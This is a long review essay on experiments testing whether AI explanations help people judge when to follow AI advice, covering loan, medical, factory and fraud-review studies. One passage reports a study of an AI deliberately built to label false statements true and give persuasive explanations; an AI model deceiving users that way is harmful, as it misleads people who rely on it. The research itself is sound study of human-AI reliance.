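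All four groups would have done better if they had accepted every recommendation. To be more accurate than an AI that is right 75% of the time, people must reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate they reject correct advice. The ratio was about 1.4 for people who saw only the overall verdict and 1.6 for those who saw everything.

Extra information can also persuade people when it shouldn't. When the verdicts from the photographs and the details agreed, people who could see both verdicts followed the AI more often than people who couldn't. But the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no detectable difference to how often people followed the AI.

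In ordinary use, agreement between separate assessments may well be a sign that the AI is right. People who had learned this elsewhere would have been sensible to rely on it, and they got no feedback during the experiment that could have taught them otherwise. The result is better evidence that people treat agreement as a reason to trust the AI than that they are wrong to do so.

### When explanations do change which advice people accept

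Explanations do not always make people accept right and wrong advice alike. Mishra and colleagues report that in a 2023 experiment, feature attributions led people to accept more of the AI's right advice without accepting more of its wrong advice. This seems to be the hotel-review experiment in which participants underused good advice, so they had a lot of room to accept more of it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers another way to separate these effects. It divides the loss in people's performance into the part due to accepting too much or too little advice overall and the part due to accepting it in the wrong cases. The paper applies this to an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, in which some people saw a heat map of influential words and others were told how accurate the AI was. Both groups lost a similar amount from accepting too much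 or too little advice, but the people told the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it.

Telling people how accurate the AI had been improved their judgement more than showing them a heat map of each review. This is a little surprising, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review. Perhaps it persuaded people to overrule the AI only when they were sure of their own answer.

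*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who received no advice, advice from an AI, or AI advice with a rule that explained it, and found different results for two tasks. Each group had about 50 people per task, and the averages again come from Schemmer and colleagues.

| Task | No advice | Advice | Advice and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn a high income? | 64% | 70% | 73% |
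| Will this defendant reoffend? | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60% |

The paper concludes that the AI's advice tended to help and that the explanations did not add to this. People already followed the advice more often when it was right, and seeing the rules did not change that. A review would have counted the study as a modest success for explanations if it included only the income task, and as a failure if it included only the reoffending task.

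### Effects that average accuracy can hide

An explanation may also change how a person thinks about the task. Haag describes a 2023 experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which people decided whether to invest in borrowers who might not repay. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw how much each of the borrower's characteristics contributed to it, as estimated by LIME. The explanations changed how much weight people gave to the information about borrowers. In some cases, this led them to rely on wrong predictions and do worse than people who saw only the prediction.

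This could matter beyond a single loan. Suppose a loan officer sees repeated explanations in which missed payments count heavily, and she starts to give them more weight herself. If the model gives them too much weight, she will tend to make the same mistakes. She may agree with the model more and feel that she has learned something, but she has lost some of the independent judgement that allowed her to catch its errors. But if the model's weighting is right, the same process would make her a better judge even when she works without it.

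Explanations can also keep people from relying on an AI whose answers get worse, as in Spatola's experiment with reasoning puzzles.

Explanations can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing average accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton and colleagues in which people looked for abusive comments online. Accuracy was about 52% with or without highlighted words, but the highlights tended to make people miss more abusive comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspected that people had read only the highlighted words. The equivalent for a lender would be more bad loans and fewer unfair refusals, which would probably change the cost of its mistakes even if the number stayed the same.

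Wrong AI advice can do more harm when it comes with a misleading explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* tested AI feedback that labelled false statements as true and true ones as false. In one of its two analyses, this feedback raised belief in false statements and lowered belief in true ones, and both effects were larger when the feedback included an explanation. In the other analysis, explanations made no detectable difference. The AI was designed to deceive, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary systems give misleading explanations.

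### Did the experiments test poor explanations on untrained people?

A proponent of explanations can accept these results and still argue that the experiments were unfair. Many used LIME or similar methods, which can be wrong about the model and hard to read, and many recruited online workers with no experience of the task. Better explanations might have a much larger effect for people experienced in the task.

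There is some evidence that explanations make decisions more accurate. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heat maps with domain experts doing real tasks. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps than with the same AI support without them. Language models may also have made readable explanations easier to produce, since rationales written by a language model greatly improved students' answers to LSAT questions in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

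But expertise can't be the whole answer, because laypeople sometimes benefit too. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 online workers classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal and concluded that AI explanations improved their performance. The workers may have been able to check the explanations against the text, as with the LSAT questions. And Bansal and colleagues' participants were already competent at the task, since they classified more than 80% of the reviews correctly without help.

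Bansal and colleagues also tested whether better explanations would improve accuracy, because people in their pilot study had asked for them. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand. They compared these phrases with LIME's highlights, using a design that showed the case for both answers when the AI was unsure. Accuracy with the hand-picked phrases was about 89.5% for beer reviews and 91% for book reviews, compared with 88% and 92% with LIME's highlights. Neither difference was significant.

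This weakens the defence less than it seems to. The researcher chose a convincing phrase for each possible answer, whether or not that answer was right. For the LSAT questions, the researcher based the arguments for right answers on the preparation book's reasoning and invented arguments for wrong answers in the same style. People therefore saw well-made arguments for wrong answers too. Mishra and colleagues' prompts may have had a similar effect, because they asked GPT-5.1 for a reason to support each verdict.

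By the formula, making every explanation more convincing raises both a and b. To be more accurate than the AI, people need explanations that are less convincing when the AI is wrong. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments worked this way, and so might a loan explanation that cited a missed payment the officer knew was a bank error. But a fluent writer, human or machine, can easily make wrong answers convincing too, by finding something plausible to say for any answer. So "better explanations" could mean ones that are more convincing in every case or ones that are less convincing when the AI is wrong, and only the second kind would help people catch mistakes.

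The argument about training has more support. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review to see whether participants had a chance to learn, for instance through practice or feedback after each case. It argues that feedback helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's, and that explanations could help by drawing attention to the features that matter. A participant who sees 16 cars but is never told the right prices cannot find out which explanations to distrust.

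Even so, explanations did not significantly help Bansal and colleagues' participants, who got feedback after each of their 50 reviews. Feedback is also hard to provide in many of the settings where people most want explanations. A lender's officers, for example, could practise only on loans it had granted. They might learn to recognise when the model was wrong to approve someone, but not when it was wrong to refuse.

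Explanations may also help some people and hinder others. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that, when people guessed locations, their openness and experience affected which form of explanation led to complementary performance. If that holds for other tasks, an average effect near zero could hide real benefits for some workers. But there are many ways to divide participants and many kinds of explanation, so some combinations will look promising by chance. A lender would need to test a pairing of personality and explanation type on new staff before using it to assign explanations.

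## What happens when professionals use explained AI at work?

Many of the experiments on accuracy tested online workers or students. Professionals know the task better, can often look up facts that the AI lacks, and usually have other cases waiting. Their experience may help them recognise a bad reason for a recommendation. But they may also already know most of what an explanation contains, and they may have no time to read it.

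### Three ways to study professionals

Researchers often give professionals prepared cases with known answers, such as old X-rays or the job applications in Dell'Acqua's recruiter study. This lets them randomly choose who sees explanations and count how often people accept right and wrong advice. But the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, and mistakes harm nobody. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only correct advice, so any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would have seemed helpful.

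In an experiment inside a working organisation, researchers vary what staff see while they do their ordinary jobs. Such an experiment can capture the effect of deadlines and colleagues, and it can measure outcomes the organisation cares about, such as money lost to fraud. It is hard to run because few people may do the job and the right answer may never be known. As a compromise, the factory and fraud experiments described below had experienced staff do their usual task on stored cases with known outcomes.

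Researchers can also observe a system already in use, which shows what people do when a patient or a family bears the consequences. But nobody assigns explanations or wrong scores at random, so other differences between cases may account for the results.

With any of these designs, a test of explanations needs a comparison with AI support without explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise an influential study of SHAP for lacking this comparison. In that study, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with an explained AI than on their own.

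### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The clearest benefit appeared in an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, which Senoner and colleagues report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. The 48 workers who took part had almost 14 years of experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, or about ten seconds per board. The defects included missing, wrong and faulty components.

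Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some randomly chosen workers also saw a heat map showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The score was the same in both groups.

Senoner and colleagues then ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists. Each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heat map. The table shows the average number of mistakes per person, calculated from the rates they report.

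| Mistake | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards missed (of 28) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected (of 172) | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| X-rays with lesions missed (of 7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Clear X-rays flagged (of 43) | 14 | 10 | 3 |

Both experiments measured balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of problem cases that people caught and the share of clear cases that they passed. With heat maps, it rose from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers, a gain of 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0). For the radiologists, it rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took detectably longer with the heat maps.

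With heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the AI's right advice (98.6%, compared with 93.5% without them) and overruled more of its wrong advice (96.9%, compared with 86.4%). The radiologists also followed more of the right advice with heat maps (82.1%, compared with 72.4%), but they overruled less of the wrong advice (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). That drop could easily be due to chance, because the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays.

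The AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. The formula from the laboratory experiments puts the rise in the factory workers' ordinary accuracy at about 5.2 points, of which about 5.0 came from accepting more correct advice. The experiment therefore shows that workers could catch the AI's mistakes, but these mistakes were too rare to account for much of the gain.

### Seeing the flagged defect

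A low score signals a defect somewhere on the board, and the worker has about ten seconds to find it. If a heat map marks an empty socket, she can see that a component is missing, and if it marks a speck of dust, she can approve the board. The heat map makes the AI's judgment easier to verify because she can see the evidence in the photograph.

A radiologist can quickly look at a patch of an image that an AI has highlighted, but she may not be able to tell what it shows. A faint shadow might be a lesion or a blood vessel crossing a rib. She still has to interpret it, and the highlight may sway her.

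When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The online workers' detection of defects rose by 11.3 points, almost the same as the factory workers' 11.0. The researchers had expected experts to benefit because they can compare a heat map with what they know about the product. The online results suggest that the factory result depended less on expertise than on the kind of defect, since people who had never inspected circuit boards professionally could apparently check the marked spot nearly as well.

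The experiment therefore provides little evidence about many other factory jobs. Inspecting a circuit board is more like checking the lease than predicting whether the pump will fail, because a heat map of sensor readings can't show a failure that hasn't happened yet.

The workers did not know how accurate the AI was, which may be a simpler explanation for much of the gain. If they had rejected every board with a score below 90 and approved the rest, their balanced accuracy would have been 95.6%, only 0.7 points below the average with heat maps. Telling them that the AI was right on 195 of 200 boards might have produced most of the improvement. The experiment didn't test this, and it had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the score itself helped.

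Even so, 73.1% of the workers with heat maps outperformed the AI alone, which they could not have done by always following its score.

### Diagnosing skin cancer

Dermatologists can see the features that an AI points out on a mole, but they usually need a biopsy to find out whether the mole is cancerous. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that explains its diagnoses with features dermatologists already use. For example, it might name thick branched lines and grey patterns, and outline where it found each one. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features that suggest the disease.

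Ordinary heat maps show which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not why. If a heat map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will tend to assume that the model used it. The model may instead have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. An explanation that names the feature avoids some of this guesswork.

In one experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The last increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

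Explanations had a much clearer effect on how the clinicians felt. Compared with seeing the AI's diagnosis alone, seeing an explanation as well raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often (79.5%, up from 77.1%). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

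Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same images again, since everyone got the explanations last. The trust ratings also partly measured agreement with the AI, averaging 7.55 when clinicians agreed with it and 4.8 when they didn't.

The effect of explanations varied between clinicians. Those who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the examination of moles under magnification, gained the most from explanations. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when they also saw explanations. But the correlation between experience and benefit was weak (0.2), so it would be premature to hide explanations from beginners.

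A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations improved accuracy slightly. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013), a gain of about one correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

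The researchers had made several changes. The AI was more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The system also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, instead of every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. A shorter explanation may have been easier to use, but the study didn't test this change separately from the others. The two results may not conflict, since a true benefit of one or two points would fit both.

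The order of the phases is a problem here too, because the dermatologists saw each image with the diagnosis alone before they saw it with an explanation. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes memory a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out practice with the task.

Explanations did not save dermatologists effort in the follow-up. Eye tracking showed that when they agreed with the AI, they rested their gaze on an average of 16.7 points per image with explanations and 14.2 without. When they disagreed, the averages were 22.7 and 19.6. Some of the increase with explanations presumably came from having more to look at on the screen.

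Half the images in the follow-up showed melanomas, but most moles seen in a clinic are plainly harmless. Chanda and colleagues say their findings may not apply in clinics.

### A biased model and the clinicians who followed it

The AI in the dermatology studies made ordinary mistakes, whereas Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from an AI with a systematic fault. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

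The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray. Each clinician judged nine patients, some without AI. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

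| Support | Change from about 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | About −9 points |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. The clinicians would have been more accurate if they had ignored the biased model, whether or not it came with explanations.

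For patients over 80, the heat maps could show that the model was responding to low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The clinicians mostly did not act on this warning.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what a heat map shows. This is hard because ribs lie over the lungs in a chest X-ray, so a highlight on bone may look like a highlight on the lung behind it. Even a clinician who notices that the model used the wrong evidence still has to make the diagnosis herself.

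The study used written cases. In practice, a hospital might notice within months that a model diagnosed pneumonia in nearly all its oldest patients. But the researchers chose crude biases, and if clinicians miss a fault that a heat map makes almost obvious, they will probably find subtler faults harder to catch.

### Which kind of explanation doctors see

The form of an explanation can influence doctors without their knowledge. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested this in *Care to Explain?* (2024) with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was about as accurate as an expert, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

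Some of the advice came with a local explanation, which directed the physician to an area of the X-ray. Other advice came with a global explanation, which gave more general reasons and, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, showed similar images from earlier examinations. The two kinds affected accuracy and trust in the AI differently, even when physicians weren't aware of any effect. The experiment compared the two kinds only with each other, so it can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

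Newer studies also examine text written by language models. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment in which Spitzer and colleagues varied how a model presented its advice to radiologists. Radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on the advice more appropriately when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, although doctors use such lists every day. This may be because radiologists can compare each step with the image, while a list looks professional and familiar but gives them no reasoning to check.

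*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, found a similar limit to what doctors can check. Staging combines separate findings into a single category that describes how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let radiologists catch errors by looking at individual lesions on the scan, but it did not let them assess how the system got from the lesions to the stage. They most trusted another kind, which followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to use.

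This fits the factory result, because the radiologists could check what was visible on the scan but not the inference from it. It may also explain why heat maps add little in some other medical tasks. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map brought this to 88.5%, but the further increase was not statistically significant.

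The same review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The one it described as most rigorous tested 118 people who were not medical experts. Their understanding, trust and satisfaction were higher with counterfactual explanations than with LIME and another method, but this is weak evidence of how a radiologist would use them.

Much of the other medical evidence concerns trust. Four of seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with higher trust. Given the results of the dermatology and respiratory-failure experiments, higher trust is little reason to expect better diagnoses.

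### Reviewing orders for fraud

Fraud analysts can't be certain from what they see on screen whether an online order is fraudulent. An unusual delivery address, for example, may mean that a thief placed the order or that the customer is buying a present. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues tested whether explanations would help three analysts decide which orders to accept. Adding a model's risk score to the order details made the analysts faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations as well restored much of the lost accuracy.

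Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' usual work, with the same three analysts and orders they had not seen before. The online retailer's model gave each order a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved most orders below 500 and rejected most above 617, so analysts mainly reviewed those in between.

In the earlier experiment, half the orders were fraudulent. The new one used the true rate among reviewed orders, about 15%. Analysts could also pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they could at work, instead of having to accept or reject it.

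Perhaps the most important change was to count money as well as correct decisions. The researchers assumed that refusing a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer $80 on average, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business. They assumed that accepting a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including bank charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

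The analysts reviewed 500 orders in each of seven conditions. Each explanation was a feature attribution that listed six features of the order. The real explanation methods were TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP), TreeInterpreter and LIME. The last two conditions were placebos, which showed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Good orders refused | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
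|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

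This time the score made the analysts more accurate as well as faster. Compared with the score alone, none of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, and together they made the analysts slower. The placebo explanations had about the same results as the real ones.

The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. With LIME, the analysts refused fewer good orders but let more fraud through, so they had both their highest accuracy and their greatest loss of revenue. An analyst who approved every order without reading it would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions. If all orders had the same value, she would also lose the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue.

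The score probably saved time mostly by reducing referrals. Analysts referred 5.9% of orders to a senior colleague without the score and 2.2% with it, and the researchers counted ten minutes for each referral. If the averages in the table include that time, as the paper implies, the drop in referrals accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Explanations made the analysts more confident but no more accurate. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score, and of 27% to 36% with the real explanations. They also noticed that the placebo explanations were poor and rated the information on the screen much lower when it included them, but this didn't change their performance.

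The analysts could already see the order details, so they learned little about the order from a list of important features. Finding out whether a customer really placed an order may require contacting her, which is one of the things a senior colleague does after a referral. This is slow, like sending a technician to the pump, but it can produce evidence that the model doesn't have.

The experiment is less conclusive than its contrast with the earlier one suggests. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the drop in the share caught, from 49.3% with the score to 38.4% with TreeSHAP, is about eight orders. Chance could produce that difference or hide a real one. The analysts also saw the score first, then the real explanations, then the placebos, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations over time.

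It is also unclear which change to the design reversed the earlier result. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts used to a low rate of fraud did badly when half the orders were fraudulent. That is plausible, but the researchers also changed the options and the number of orders, and the analysts had already taken part in one such experiment. Still, a retailer that had relied on the earlier study might have paid for explanations that only slowed its analysts down.

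### Overriding a wrong score

In the fraud and medical experiments, the decisions did not affect any customers or patients. By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a system in use at a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff decide which reports need a closer look. The system gives them a score for the risk to the child.

In some of these cases, the score on the screen was a wrong estimate of the risk. The staff changed their decisions after the system was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

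This looks like the opposite of what Jabbour and colleagues found, but the hotline staff had an advantage over the clinicians. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* says the system had miscalculated information about families' previous contact with child welfare services, and the staff could look up the correct information in their own records. They also used their experience and outside information to pick out some low-scoring cases for a closer look.

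The errors came from a system fault and weren't assigned at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from other cases in ways that also affected the staff's decisions. But deliberately showing staff false risk scores for real children would be hard to justify, so observation may be the only acceptable way to study how staff respond to wrong scores.

The staff seem to have caught the errors by comparing the score with the records, without an explanation of how the system had reached the score. An explanation might have made this easier. If it had listed "no earlier reports" for a family with three reports on file, anyone who opened the file would have seen the mistake. But an explanation would not have helped them catch a score that was wrong about the child even though the system had calculated it correctly from accurate records.

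## Which designs help people catch the AI's errors?

Staff at the child-maltreatment hotline could catch wrong scores because they could check them against their own records. Most explanations don't give people anything similar to check the AI's output against. Some researchers have therefore changed other parts of the design, such as when people see the AI's advice, which explanation comes with it, or whether they get a recommendation at all.

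### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to reason about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the meal experiment mentioned earlier, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs. Participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and choose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

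Some people saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table combines these last three groups under "forcing".

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the main source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
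| Chose the best replacement too, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Chose the best replacement too, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but it undid less than half of the harm done by the wrong advice, since people who never saw the AI found the main source in 49% of those meals. Forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy over all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, the share who found the main source fell from about 72% to 67% with forcing. That drop may be due to chance, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even a small loss when it was right cancels most of the gain when it was wrong.

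People liked these more effective designs less than simple explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy mental effort. If a lender introduced forcing, the loan officers who need help most might therefore benefit least. Riva, interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such designs more readily than consumers, who usually abandon them.

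A milder option is to give people only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, as in the maze experiments, people can check a full explanation against the problem, so there was little reason to withhold part of it.

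Experts who decide first may also stick to their own answers. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice used it less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

Cognitive forcing seems best for serious, infrequent decisions that a person could make fairly well alone. A 30-second wait on each file would add 20 minutes to a loan officer's 40 files, and making her own full decision on each would take much longer. The person doesn't have to be able to check the AI's answer, but needs some basis for an opinion. An engineer has no such basis if the only evidence of a failing pump is a pattern in thousands of sensor readings.

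### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his design, called evaluative AI, the person chooses which possibilities to consider, and the system shows evidence for and against each one. It doesn't have to recommend any of them. Miller hopes this will stop people from focusing on the AI's answer and then looking for reasons to accept or reject it.

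Le and colleagues built such a system with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the fact if it is false).

Suppose an applicant has missed two payments, which is true of 30% of borrowers who later default and 10% of those who repay. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives the missed payments a weight of 1.1 towards default. The applicant has also kept the same job for five years, which is true of 40% of defaulters and 80% of repayers. That ratio is 0.5, which gives a weight of −0.7. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights add up to 0.4, which is slight evidence for default. An officer who knows that the bank caused a missed payment can discount the first weight and keep the second.

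In two online experiments, people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price from six facts, such as its age and location. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices, also without the answer. The third group judged most accurately. Compared with the people who saw the AI's answer, they made the same mistakes as the AI less often, but they were wrong slightly more often when the AI was right.

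People could still work out the AI's hidden recommendation by adding up the weights of evidence. Each price range was equally common in the data, and by Le and colleagues' own formula, the AI then picks the range with the most total evidence. The design is also less useful when there are only two possibilities, such as default and repayment. Evidence for one is then equally strong evidence against the other, so a loan officer who saw both lists would see the same numbers with the signs reversed.

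Le and colleagues also found that people who saw evidence for every price relied more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge, even though the design is supposed to support people's own reasoning. This shift may have helped with house prices, where the participants were laypeople, but it could hurt if the person has important information that the model lacks.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the method to images, with a tool that shows evidence for and against several skin-cancer diagnoses. The method suits a diagnosis with several plausible answers better than it suits a loan decision.

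The evidence from other tests is mixed. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues that compared recommendations, a balanced list of pros and cons, and arguments against the user's preferred answer. Each had advantages, but none was best throughout. In a study of pilots, a system that highlighted problems at nearby airports led to less overreliance and was better accepted than one that recommended an airport. The pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of support.

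Reicherts and colleagues' own experiment involved decisions with no single right answer. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, chose funds for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old investor. In one round of trading, a language model recommended what to buy and sell. In another, participants first wrote their plan and reasons, and the model inserted comments into their text about points they had overlooked, such as two funds covering the same region.

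| | Recommendations | Comments on their own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Found the AI helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Got new insights from the AI | 67% | 52% |

Participants took 45% of their trades from the recommendations. With comments, only 23% of their trades departed from the plan they had written. The comments led to a slightly better spread of investments across countries, while the recommendations led to a slightly better spread across sectors. With 21 people and invented share prices, these differences are weak evidence about which design produces better investments. The time required is clearer, as people spent about eight minutes just writing down their reasons. They split evenly over which design they preferred.

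Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. Evaluative AI makes more sense when someone has several plausible options, time to compare them and knowledge of her own to add. She should be able to judge the evidence, even if she can't check the final answer. A doctor can judge a patient's symptoms more easily than an engineer can judge a pattern in vibration data.

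### Adapting the explanation to the person

The same explanation is unlikely to help both people who follow too much advice and people who follow too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to give people whichever explanation would correct their current tendency. Laypeople answered two-option science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

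These trust ratings predicted whether doctors would accept the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

If the trust rating was below 5, the system added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, the system gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In cases where the person and the AI had initially disagreed, the supporting explanations cut underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low. The counter-explanations cut overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

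Sixty people then tried the science questions with a real language model, half of them with adapted explanations.

| When the person and the AI first disagreed | No adaptation | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Some of the benefit may have come from extra time, because people who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, a ten-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" before it gave its advice did not help when trust was low.

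High trust in an AI can be justified, since the AI may be much more accurate than its user. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing people's trust with the system's reliability.

Finding out how much someone trusts the system is harder. Few people at work would fill in a rating after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the earlier problems, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings, and the method was poor at identifying low or high trust.

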